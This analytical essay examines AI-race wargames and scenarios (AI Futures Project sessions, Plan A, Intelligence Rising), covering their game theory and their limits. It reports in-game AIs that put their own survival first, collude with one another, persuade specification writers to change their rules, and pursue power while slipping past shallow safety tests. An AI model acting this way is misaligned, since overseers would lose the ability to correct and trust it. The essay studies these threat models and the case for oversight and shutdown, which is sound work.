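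The exercise can make a superintelligence look too strong as well as too weak. Because a human plays the AI, a game in which people keep control is little evidence that they could control a real superintelligence. A game in which they lose is also weaker evidence than it seems. The real US government has agencies and months to deliberate, while in the game it is played by one or a few people who have the same half hour as the AI's player. The facilitator's rulings can also favor the AI. The AI's player may announce that it gets past some safeguard without being able to say how, and the facilitator, who knows the AI is supposed to be brilliant, has to guess whether a superintelligence would manage it. A generous ruling can give the AI a victory that the player's plan didn't earn.

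A person playing a capable AI can more credibly show how others treat it when they are unsure what it wants. Goldman reports that in the 2025 session, other characters asked Adler's AI for advice about superintelligence, though it would put its own survival before their interests. Adler didn't need superhuman ability to make the exchange awkward, because that depended on the other characters needing advice and having an expert in the room.

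### Adler's conclusions

Adler told Goldman that he was surprised by where the conflict arose. During the game, the organisers added a second AI player, who controlled a rogue AI in the hands of the Chinese government. Adler came away thinking that AI systems connecting with one another and competing for victory might be a bigger problem than a power struggle between people and AI, and that these systems might also collude. He therefore considers it very important how directly AI systems will be able to communicate, and wants people to monitor their messages to one another.

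Karnofsky also expected more than one powerful system, but in his posts the AI systems are mainly tools or dangers for Magma to manage. In the exercise, two people playing AIs can make offers to each other, so a bargain between AI systems becomes an obvious possibility.

However, the organisers' choices contributed a good deal to this result. They gave two people rival AI roles in a game about power, and those two players paid attention to each other. If the facilitator had kept only one AI player, or had ruled that the companies' systems couldn't reach one another, the same group might have left with a different worry. The session shows that people can readily imagine a struggle or an alliance between AIs, but not that either is more likely than a struggle between AI and people.

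Adler's proposed remedy comes from computer security, where an organisation that fears insider threats arranges its systems so that even a dishonest employee can't do serious harm. He wants companies to treat powerful AI the same way, with practical means to supervise, restrict or shut it down even if it resists, instead of just hoping that it stays aligned. The proposal follows naturally from his role in the exercise, where he spent an afternoon playing an AI with its own agenda.

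It is hard to say how much of it he owes to the game. He evidently thinks the game made a difference, since he titled his takeaways, published in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. But he had already spent four years at OpenAI, is a friend and former teammate of Kokotajlo, and is named in the acknowledgements of *AI 2027*, so he knew the subject and the organisers well before he played. He is also only one participant describing one session, and the other eleven players may have noticed quite different things.

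### How the games end

The AI Futures Project writes that every exercise is different, but most end with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. The AGI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. There are always cyberattacks. In some games China invades Taiwan, and in a few the conflict escalates to a third world war.

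Some of these endings result more from the setup than from the players' choices. According to Adler, AI abilities in the simulation advance at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts. That scenario takes about nine months to get from its superhuman coder to superhuman AI, and the game's six two-month turns cover a year, so most groups will reach superintelligence unless somebody stops it. It is still of some interest that most groups don't stop it, but the Project doesn't report how many tried and failed, how many agreed on a pause that later collapsed, or how many never considered one.

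The built-in pace is also the part of *AI 2027* that critics dispute most. Goldman mentions objections that the scenario underestimated hardware limits, energy limits and regulatory obstacles, and that AI systems could not improve themselves so quickly. Players can't test these objections, because the organisers set the pace before the session starts. Adler replied that the forecasters don't claim their world will definitely come about, only that people should be ready if it does. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but it doesn't answer the objections to the forecast.

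The split between aligned and misaligned AI also depends on the setup. If dice set the AI's goals in most sessions, as they did in Adler's, the share of games with a misaligned AI largely reflects the odds the organisers chose. The cyberattacks in every game are also unsurprising, since the original version opens just after China has stolen an American company's model, and players can easily order a cyberattack and deny it afterwards.

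The war over Taiwan, the world war and the inattentive governments are more informative. Nothing in the starting situation makes them happen, so they depend on the players' decisions and the facilitator's rulings. A count would be most useful for these outcomes, but the Project does not appear to have published one. Its current team page lists tabletop exercises among the duties of its managing director, Lauren Mangla, so the work evidently continues, but the page gives no results.

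Even an exact count of outcomes would need careful interpretation. If, for illustration, "a few" meant 3 world wars in 30 games, and every game were an independent trial under the same conditions, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 2% to about 27%. But conditions varied between games. The later version starts nine months later with a different AI, the cast grows or shrinks with the group, and a congressional staffer will play the president differently from a machine-learning researcher. In variants such as the "Plan A" and "Optimal China" games, the organisers also change the assumptions about how a government behaves. A useful table would record each game's starting date, the players' backgrounds, the AI's goals, the facilitator's main rulings and the outcome.

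An online version could make such records routine. In its call for a developer, the Project hoped that millions of people would eventually play, with language models playing the other characters so that no facilitator was needed. One commenter urged it to allow any mixture of people and models from the start. The Project expected the online game to look and feel very different from a session in a room, and the game would probably measure something different too. A player who bargains with a simulated president learns how a language model predicts a president would behave, and if the same model plays the president in every game, every game would repeat the same assumptions.

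## Whether players' incentives make a scenario more realistic

In a footnote to its post on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project argues on theoretical grounds that its role-play exercise produces scenarios that are "roughly in equilibrium", because each participant follows the incentives and goals of an assigned role. Each actor has a player to keep its behavior consistent with its incentives, which a lone writer would have to do for every actor in the story.

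Equilibrium has an exact meaning in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Let sᵢ be actor i's choice, s₋ᵢ the choices of everybody else, and uᵢ the value of the result by actor i's own standards. The choices marked with a star form an equilibrium if, for every actor i and every other choice sᵢ open to it,

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*)

In an equilibrium, no actor could gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs, but the outcome can still be terrible for all of them.

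To get from role-play to a realistic scenario, one has to accept something like this:

1. The goals and constraints that come with a role resemble those of the real actor.
2. The player pursues those goals rather than others.
3. The player is good enough to find the moves that matter.
4. If all the players do this, their choices come close to an equilibrium.
5. The real actors would end up in an equilibrium too, and in the same one.

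The claim in the Project's footnote depends only on the middle three, and the word "roughly" leaves room for error, but treating a session as evidence about the world requires all five.

Players' goals match those of the real actors more closely in some roles than in others. Someone from an AI company can probably say what its management wants. If the person playing China is only guessing what Beijing wants, the players' choices can at best be in equilibrium given that guess. The organisers can only draw the AI systems' goals at random.

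Players also have goals of their own. Adler's group hoped for a peaceful ending, while others may want an eventful game, and a war that would ruin a real president has no such consequences for the person playing one. Skill is a problem too. In an equilibrium, no actor has a better move available, but a player with half an hour can only show that they didn't think of one.

Even skilful, dutiful players may not reach an equilibrium. They act at about the same time and partly in secret, so each responds to what they expect the others to do. In the invented turn earlier, the safety team did its best with what it knew, but it would have chosen differently if it had known that security officers were already reading the company's messages. Real governments and companies misjudge one another in the same way, so a misjudgment like this can make a scenario more realistic while moving it further from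 equilibrium.

### When incentives settle the outcome

The assumption that real actors would reach the same equilibrium as the players fails in some simple cases. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each choose whether to delay their next system for safety or continue. In the tables, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative.

In the first game, a developer that continues while its rival delays gains a large advantage:

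| | B delays | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 5 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same goes for B. The only equilibrium of this prisoner's dilemma is for both to continue, which gives each 1, although each would get 3 if both delayed.

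In the second game, continuing alone is less attractive, perhaps because the developer would be rushing out a system that it can't control:

| | B delays | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B delays, A gets 4 by delaying and only 3 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by delaying and 2 by continuing. The game has two stable equilibria, one in which both delay and one in which both continue. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

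In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on how much the players trust each other. Let p be the probability A assigns to B delaying. Delaying is worth 4p to A, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Delaying is better when 4p > p + 2, or when p is above two thirds. If A is 60% sure that B will delay, delaying is worth 2.4 and continuing 2.6, so A continues. If A is 70% sure, delaying is worth 2.8 and continuing 2.7, so A delays. Two groups of players could follow identical roles perfectly and still reach opposite outcomes because the players in one group trusted each other slightly more.

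Organisers can therefore learn little from a session about a prisoner's dilemma that they couldn't work out beforehand, except whether players find a way to change the game. A session about a stag hunt can end in cooperation or defection. It may show how trust forms or breaks down between those particular players, but the incentives alone don't make either ending more likely.

People disagree about which game the actual race resembles. According to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the United States and China could be in a prisoner's dilemma, with each fearing that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. The two governments could also decide that the risks of hurrying outweigh the advantage of being first, which would make cooperation possible. In the first table, this would lower the 5 that a lone developer gets for continuing. If it fell to 2, for example,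 the best reply to a delay would be to delay, while the best reply to continuing would still be to continue, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. A change in the two governments' beliefs about the danger would be enough to cause this, even without new technology.

A nearcast assumes part of the answer if it supposes, as Karnofsky's does, that a company can delay because its rivals are about as cautious as it is. Shared caution is the better of two possible outcomes in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rivals would have reason to abandon it.

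### Two cautious governments, two endings

A player has described two of the AI Futures Project's exercises, in which the organisers made different governments cautious. In "Plan A", the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both the risk of extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The leading companies, the safety community, Europe and the others behaved as the players expected their real counterparts to behave, and the AIs won easily.

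The player explains the difference by what each government would get without a deal, which negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Without a deal, America would probably win the race and China would lose it, and both would run the same risk of an AI takeover. China was therefore happy to accept almost any terms for a pause that gave it a share of the future when America proposed one. But when China proposed a pause, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care much about AI takeover. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

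Some invented figures make the reasoning easier to check. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 in total if people stay in control and nothing if they don't. If the race continues, America expects to get 90 and China 10, unless AI takes over first, which happens with probability r. A deal would give America 60 and China 40, and cut the chance of a takeover to 5%. The deal is worth 0.95 × 60 = 57 to America and 0.95 × 40 = 38 to China. Racing is worth 90(1 − r) to America and 10(1 − r) to China, so China prefers the deal whatever the value of r. America prefers it only if it believes r is above about 37%.

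A president who puts the risk at 50% values the race at 45 and signs, but one who puts it at 10% values the race at 81 and refuses, however worried and competent the Chinese government is. China could still tempt the second president by giving up more. A split of 86 to 14 would be worth 81.7 to America and 13.3 to China, more than either could expect from the race. But that split is close to the American dominance that China's player had to treat as unacceptable, so on these figures China failed partly because of the goals that came with its role.

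Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. He would like to try again and see whether it can win by pressing for a deal earlier and harder. China also had little time to find allies or close the gap in computing power, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a much bolder course for a state that is behind. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The name and the logic come from nuclear deterrence. A state with nothing to offer may still be able to make a threat. If, in the invented figures, China could credibly reduce America's gain from racing from 90 to 50, even the president who puts the takeover risk at 10% would value the race at only 45 and prefer the deal at 57. Arithmetic can't settle whether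 Washington would believe the threat or answer it with an attack of its own, but two players could at least explore the question.

The two games fit the explanation about alternatives to a deal, but they differed in more than one government's character. The organisers draw the AI's goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. In "Optimal China", the AI strongly sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for outrageous acts that the AI wouldn't have committed anyway. The player doesn't describe the AI's goals in the "Plan A" game. A milder AI there might have helped the humans, although a long pause would have helped them in any case. The account also follows the Chatham House Rule and leaves out its author's role, so readers can't tell whether the author played on China's side.

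### What else happened in the game

The player also observed that AIs in the game could take control by persuasion quite early, when they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. Once the AIs were capable enough, every strategically important person needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used every conflict between people to advance their own aims. The player isn't sure that real systems will be so persuasive.

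The demand for advisers looks like a prisoner's dilemma. A president whose rivals all take excellent AI advice will negotiate badly without it. Each leader does better by listening to an adviser, whatever the others do, but together they give the AIs influence over every side. Someone writing a scenario alone could have worked this out, but players who need advice and can get it from someone at the table will probably notice this sooner.

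Persuasion can also undermine a safeguard that otherwise works. Suppose an AI has the wrong goals but reliably follows a written specification of how it should behave, and lets people correct it. It isn't very dangerous as long as the specification is good. But if it can influence the people who write the specification, they may rewrite it to suit the AI's values, and its obedience would then no longer protect people.

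The group used OpenAI's published specification for its models as a reference. The AIs in the game interpreted it as putting principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt. AIs with different prompts also came into conflict. Somebody planning for a struggle over an AI company might think of its board or shareholders before the people who can edit the system prompt.

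At one point in the game, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because a month of their production was now a larger share of what remained. If, for illustration, Taiwan adds 3% to the world's stock of computing power each month and the strikes destroy 80% of that stock, the same monthly production then adds 15%. The player notes that something similar could happen without an attack, if a far more efficient kind of AI needed a new kind of chip.

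The arithmetic is simple and doesn't depend on the players' skill or on what any government wants. It would hold even if the strikes were foolish. This seems to be the safest kind of finding to take from a single game, because a reader can check it without trusting the players. The AIs' success at persuasion is a much less secure finding because a facilitator decides how persuasive a superhuman argument is.

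### A written scenario with one perfect actor

The AI Futures Project also published a written scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), in which a cautious American government seeks a deal. Whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction, *Plan A* recommends a course for governments that its authors consider plausible enough to aim for. The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Ryan Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo.

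Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that benefits them. In the late 2020s, the president proposes that America and China regulate AI together. China agrees because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The player gave the same reasoning for the "Plan A" game, where the American role came with the same unusual wisdom.

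The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the authors expect them to find 98.5%. Nearly all the existing chips go to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing. From the early 2030s, the countries raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people. They then use those systems to work on alignment until they are confident enough to hand some powers over to AI around 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The authors hope gains on this scale will leave both governments with more to lose by breaking the deal.

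It is unclear what part the exercises played in *Plan A*. The AI Futures Project listed wargames among the sources of *AI 2027* but didn't mention any when it announced *Plan A*. At least one group played a similar situation and reached a similar result, but the player who described the session doesn't say whether it changed the text. The organisers had also given that group the same helpful American government as in *Plan A*, so the game isn't independent support for the scenario.

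In the first table's terms, the inspections are meant to make mutual delay stable. Let q be the probability that one government catches the other continuing in secret, and suppose that the government that catches the other then resumes too, so that both get 1. A government that cheats can expect 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, which is less than the 3 from mutual delay once q is above one half. But if either government expects the other to cheat from the start, it still does better by continuing openly. Verification therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which somebody still has to get both sides to delay.

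The AI Futures Project argues that cheating wouldn't be worth trying, because a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. A reader of its follow-up post replied that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China could gain from signing and cheating even if its project failed. They disagree more about the payoff from a failed attempt than about the odds of success. If q, the chance of being caught, is 0.9, cheating is worth 0.5 + 0.9c, where c is what a cheat gets after being caught. If c is 1, the total is 1.4, far below the 3 from keeping the agreement. Cheating is worth more only if c is above about 2.8, so being caught would have to be almost as good as keeping the agreement. That seems unlikely if discovery restarts a race that China was losing, and more likely if China used the delay to catch up.

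The plan also raises the penalty for being caught breaking the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction, in which America puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. A government that detects a breach can withhold the messages and stop the other's computers. The plan needs this threat because the deal lets the world build up enormous computing power. If the deal collapsed with that power intact, an uncontrolled acceleration could be much faster than if nobody had paused.

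*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, questions whether either government would accept having such a weapon held over its own economy. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a consensus among a panel of experts known for disagreeing. A country that depended less on AI could trigger the destruction on purpose and come out ahead. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before a country resorts to destruction. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after deployment, which American regulators want to ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other by phone, and Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

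One of the plan's authors replied that this loose arrangement would still be better than the present one, and invited the critic to suggest a better institution. That is a fair comparison between policies, but it doesn't show that the call would end in a ban, because the same team wrote both sides of the conversation. In an exercise, two people could play out the call, each with a reason to refuse.

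Whether China would want the deal is also disputed. The critic points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that being some months behind in AI will ruin it. In the AI Futures Project's reply, an author conceded that this would weaken the case for China agreeing, but added that it would give America more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually has more reason to want one. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a harder objection. China might accept equality with America but never a deal that fixes American superiority, while America would insist on staying ahead, so no terms would be acceptable to both. Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms would be difficult to find, but notes that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible before they were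 signed.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. He notes that the plan's individual authors give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and put the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. They never claimed to test whether Washington would adopt the plan. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario just assumes the government does what they recommend. But the "Optimal China" game in effect dropped this assumption, since other players ran America as they expected it to behave, and the deal failed. Together, the two games support Friedman's objection at least as much as they support the plan.

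Kokotajlo also regrets the order of events in the scenario. Almost nothing important happens until the agreement with China, and he now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it would make the agreement easier to reach and may also be easier to pass. A player who started as president and had to act on the first turn might well have begun with regulation.

### Leaders who ignore the national interest

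One reader of the scenario scrutiny post thought that the equilibrium test fails for a president like Donald Trump, and mentioned tariffs and incoherent export controls. The reader argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over AI, American policy would change a great deal even though the two countries' incentives would barely change.

The AI Futures Project replied that it uses equilibrium as a check on plans and doesn't claim the world is actually in equilibrium. It considers a plan weaker if the plan works only when some major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives suggest. Such a plan may still be viable if its author can argue that, for example, the president probably will behave irrationally in the required way.

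This argument supports the check better than it supports the footnote. If leaders often act against their interests, a session in which every player follows incentives will be less realistic than one in which the president's player occasionally loses his temper. Telling players to do what their characters realistically would do then produces a different game from telling them to pursue their characters' goals. The Project's reasoning about equilibrium fits the game in which players pursue goals, but a reader who wants a forecast should prefer the one in which they act realistically.

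Giving the role the right goals answers part of the objection. A president may want to win an election, punish an enemy or look strong on television, and can pursue all of these rationally at the country's expense. A commenter on the Project's announcement of *Plan A* said that politicians follow a different rationality from policy analysts, and asked why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies in the scenario, since many voters dislike them. Organisers could easily give a player that motive. Whims and insults are harder to write into a role, and organisers who want them may have to leave them to the player or to dice.

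Beliefs matter as much as goals here. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined that somebody had found a very efficient way to build superintelligence and only the American and Chinese governments knew it. Each could then run such systems in secret, so inspections could no longer enforce the agreement. It would last only if each government feared its own superintelligence enough not to run one even when nobody was watching. That takes a much stronger belief in the danger than signing the agreement did. A player whose role describes a leader only as "cautious" can't tell which of the two beliefs the leader holds.

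### Replays that could test the result

A single playthrough can't show that its outcome was an equilibrium, even if everybody played well. In a game of several turns, an actor's "choice" in the definition is a complete plan, including how it would respond to moves that nobody makes. In the "Plan A" game, China may have kept the agreement because it feared how America would respond to cheating. Since China didn't cheat, nobody learned what that response would have been. And when China loses, readers can't tell from the story whether it was bound to lose or its player missed something.

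Looking for a better move is easier than proving that none exists. Organisers could run "Optimal China" again with the same starting date, the same goals for the AI and the same American player, but give China to a player who plans to push for a deal on the first turn. If China does clearly better, its earlier play wasn't the best reply to that American government. If it loses again, the original result becomes somewhat more credible, though a third player might still do better.

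The American player will have learned from the first game, which makes the comparison a little less reliable. Before the first session, the organisers could ask that player to write down which offers America would accept and how it would respond to a threat of sabotage, then hold the player to those answers in the replay. They could also swap the two roles, since someone who has just refused China's offers as president may know better than anyone what would have worked.

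Other replays would test the explanation about alternatives to a deal. The organisers could keep China's role unchanged and tell successive American players that their advisers put the risk of AI takeover at 10%, 30% or 50%. If the explanation is right, agreement should become more common as the figure rises, whatever China does. The organisers could also start the game a year earlier, to separate the effect of China's weak position from that of its lack of time, or let China threaten American data centres from the first turn. Each version would need several runs, since one group's result could be luck.

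The easiest test doesn't need a second session. When a game ends, the organisers could reveal every secret action and ask each player whether, given what the others did, they would change any of their own choices. In equilibrium, every player would say no. If a player says yes and can name a better move, the scenario was out of equilibrium at that turn, and the organisers can go back and replay it.

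## Companies and states in a race: the Intelligence Rising games

The largest published record of AI race games comes from Intelligence Rising, in which four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, compete to develop very advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

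The core rules stayed the same across games, so a pattern that many groups produced is less likely to be one group's luck. It may still come from the rules themselves, or from the three people who ran the games and later wrote about them. The games were also not controlled replays, because the organisers didn't change one role at a time while holding everything else fixed.

### From free play to fixed rules

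The game grew out of a three-person role-play about AI futures that Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined while visiting Oxford in 2017. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the next two years of development, which included over 30 events for groups of 3 to 70 people.

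At first, players chose their own roles, from presidents to advocacy groups, and could try whatever they liked. The organisers wanted them to be realistic without being too conservative, so they asked that about one action in ten be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality. In one game, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, though a basic income kept most people content. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Someone had built AGI, and sources in the story were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

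Free play explored a wide range of situations, but Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across such different games. The results also depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about the world. So in 2019 they wrote rules for research and fixed the roles at eight: a president and a defence minister each for the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research each for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent.

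*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, roughly describes the rules after further changes for online play. In each round, a team takes two actions of its own invention, such as passing a law, bribing an engineer or blockading a port, and at least one must be public. It also assigns all its AI "talent" to projects on a technology tree, where earlier discoveries unlock later ones. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices at once.

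Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard (military), soft (influence) and cyber. The facilitator usually rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the 2019 version, each unit of talent gave a research project one die. If one success is enough, a project with one unit succeeds a third of the time, and a project with three units succeeds about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). A round takes about half an hour and represents two years, so one sitting covers roughly a decade. The AI Futures Project's turns last about as long but cover only one to three months.

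A team wins if it safely develops one of two final technologies. One is AGI, which in the game means an AI that pursues goals of its own, and the other is "comprehensive AI services", which does the same work without a single goal-driven agent. A team can also win by keeping its budget or one of its powers three points above everybody else's for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody deploys a final technology without enough safety work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call both technologies "radically transformative" and reserve "transformative" for changes on the scale of electricity. "Radically transformative" roughly matches what Karnofsky calls transformative AI.

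The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly so that players would take fast progress seriously. The fast pace also kept the geopolitics familiar until the end of the game, which is close to what a nearcast assumes. To the designers' "chagrin", the pace has since proved more accurate than they expected.

### Who played, and who kept the records

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher each ran between 15 and 20 of the 43 games, some of them jointly. They were supposed to fill in a form after every game, but completed only 17 forms. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator the forms from that person's own games. The three facilitators then listed their insights separately and sorted them into groups together. Much of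 the evidence therefore comes from their memories of the games. The form asked how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage, had featured in the game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't publish the answers.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, who usually knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. The groups came from university courses, student societies, think tanks, AI companies and insurance companies. The list of groups has no category for governments, so the people playing presidents and ministers had probably seldom worked in government. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is much more common than elsewhere.

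Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The same three people designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly compared notes, so their recollections aren't independent. Most groups heard of the game by word of mouth, and the players tended to be young, affluent, educated people from Europe and North America.

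The 43 games also don't show how playing affected the players. The facilitators had the impression that people could change their minds a great deal, especially about whether transformative AI was possible at all. CSER says the team surveys participants before and after play, and that the results will come out "shortly". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024 preprint) cites a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and colleagues, and the 2025 version still calls it forthcoming. The team does not appear to have published the evaluation.

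For the games themselves, Gruetzemacher and colleagues give frequencies almost entirely in words:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| A team delayed deploying a final technology because of imminent safety concerns | Never |
| Somebody stole model weights or research secrets | Among the most common events |
| At least one actor championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| States raced through companies that they backed | Most games |
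| States raced each other directly | A "large minority" of games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power | About a third of the most recent games |
| The runner-up attacked the leader | "Quite a few" games |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | "A few" games |
| States agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly | "Few" games |

The only fraction in the table is a third of the most recent games, and the paper doesn't give the number of recent games or the number of games that ended well.

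### Races that end in an attack

The companies almost always start racing when all research is public. They poach each other's researchers and put most of their talent into basic research, leaving safety until the final technology is close. Often more than one team reaches it on the last turn. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (a figure chosen for illustration), the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two systems and 51% with three. A solo author could work this out from the rule without running the game.

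The runner-up, usually a government allied with its own country's company, may attack the leader before the leader can deploy its AI system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think fear motivates these attacks. A state that is behind may see its rival's system as a threat to its existence unless the two sides have already agreed that each will keep its independence.

This finding didn't require 43 games either. Hendrycks and colleagues reached the idea of preventive sabotage by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and Karnofsky's nearcast already describes governments threatening force against dangerous projects. The rules also reduce the consequences of attacking, because the game ends when somebody safely deploys a final technology and a president who starts a war on the last turn doesn't have to govern in its aftermath.

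Players seem to have contributed more to a narrower observation, that building up cyber power is more destabilising than building up armed forces. One explanation is again a rule, which lets teams add to their cyber power in secret. The other is that many players saw hacking as a smaller breach of norms than military action, so they did it more freely. Late in the game, one side was surprisingly often ahead in research while the other was ahead in hacking. A theft on the final turn could then give the other side the lead, with no time left to negotiate. *AI 2027* also includes a theft of model weights, but early enough for both sides to adjust.

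The facilitators' assumptions also affected how much damage an attack did. When China seized the chip factories, American companies fell well behind but didn't stop. The facilitators had assumed that new factories in Arizona would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027. By the time they wrote the paper, they expected this to happen in 2028, and they note that losing the seized factories in reality could be worse than it was in their games.

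The most surprising result, shown in the first row of the table, is that no team held back a final technology because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game, and many of the players already knew about the concerns over AI safety. The rules allowed teams to wait and gave them a reason to, since an unsafe system meant that everyone lost. But a team that waited could also lose to a rival, and waiting was a dull way to end the session. Some groups paused research earlier, which often led to a better ending, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such caution may be less realistic.

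Karnofsky assumed that Magma had time to delay deployment. These games show that people who understand the case for waiting can still talk themselves out of it when a rival is close. Someone writing a nearcast that assumes cautious rivals has no occasion to discover this. The games don't prove that a real company would refuse to wait.

### Agreements and how they failed

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always require coordination between actors with strong reasons to compete. This follows partly from the game's setup. A game ends well only if every deployed system is safe and war is avoided, and one team can seldom secure both alone. The players' slides don't list any victory that teams can share, so the rules don't reward cooperation.

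The rules also provide for cheating. After a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each party whether it will comply, and makes cheating easier or harder depending on how much work went into verification. Usually at least one party with plenty of research capacity cheats, as the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section predicts. Real governments can also cheat, but no facilitator asks them whether they want to.

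Avin and colleagues had run a small number of structured games by 2019. In those games, they saw players cooperate more often when they started early, when they were already inclined to help each other, or when an accident or an unsafe technology threatened them all. Players sometimes forgave earlier spying and sabotage once such a threat appeared. In the later games, governments that left their negotiations to the end usually failed to agree on terms.

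Gruetzemacher and three of the players published accounts of one online game that show in detail how an agreement failed. The American team spent about six years of game time persuading the others to stop most research into new AI capabilities and share their safety research. Companies that nobody was playing continued their capabilities research anyway, and China was quietly building up enough cyber power to win. To prevent a Chinese win, the American team agreed to ignore some forbidden research by Alphabet into cyber weapons. Alphabet's player openly worked on AGI instead. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China went on to deploy a safe system and rule the world.

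Some parts of this story come from the rules. China's cyber power was so alarming because a three-point lead wins the game, and the American team realised what Alphabet was doing only after using both its actions for the turn. Others come from the players. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, and Gruetzemacher thought the open breach was unrealistic. China's player had asked for the role because the other participants seemed likely to be kind and cooperative, and so easy to outmanoeuvre.

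The players themselves came up with the bargain that broke the agreement. The team that had worked hardest for a treaty allowed what it took to be a small breach, because it was afraid of losing in another way. In an earlier round, China's player had hurriedly copied out a new draft of the treaty and left out a promise not to hack, and the American player signed it without noticing. An author could invent either mistake but would have to explain why a competent negotiator made it, whereas players can make such mistakes simply because they are short of time.

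A game can end badly even when everyone keeps an agreement. The facilitator still typically rolls a die to decide whether the final system is safe, so some of the disasters in these games happened to groups that had done nearly everything right.

### Companies and their governments

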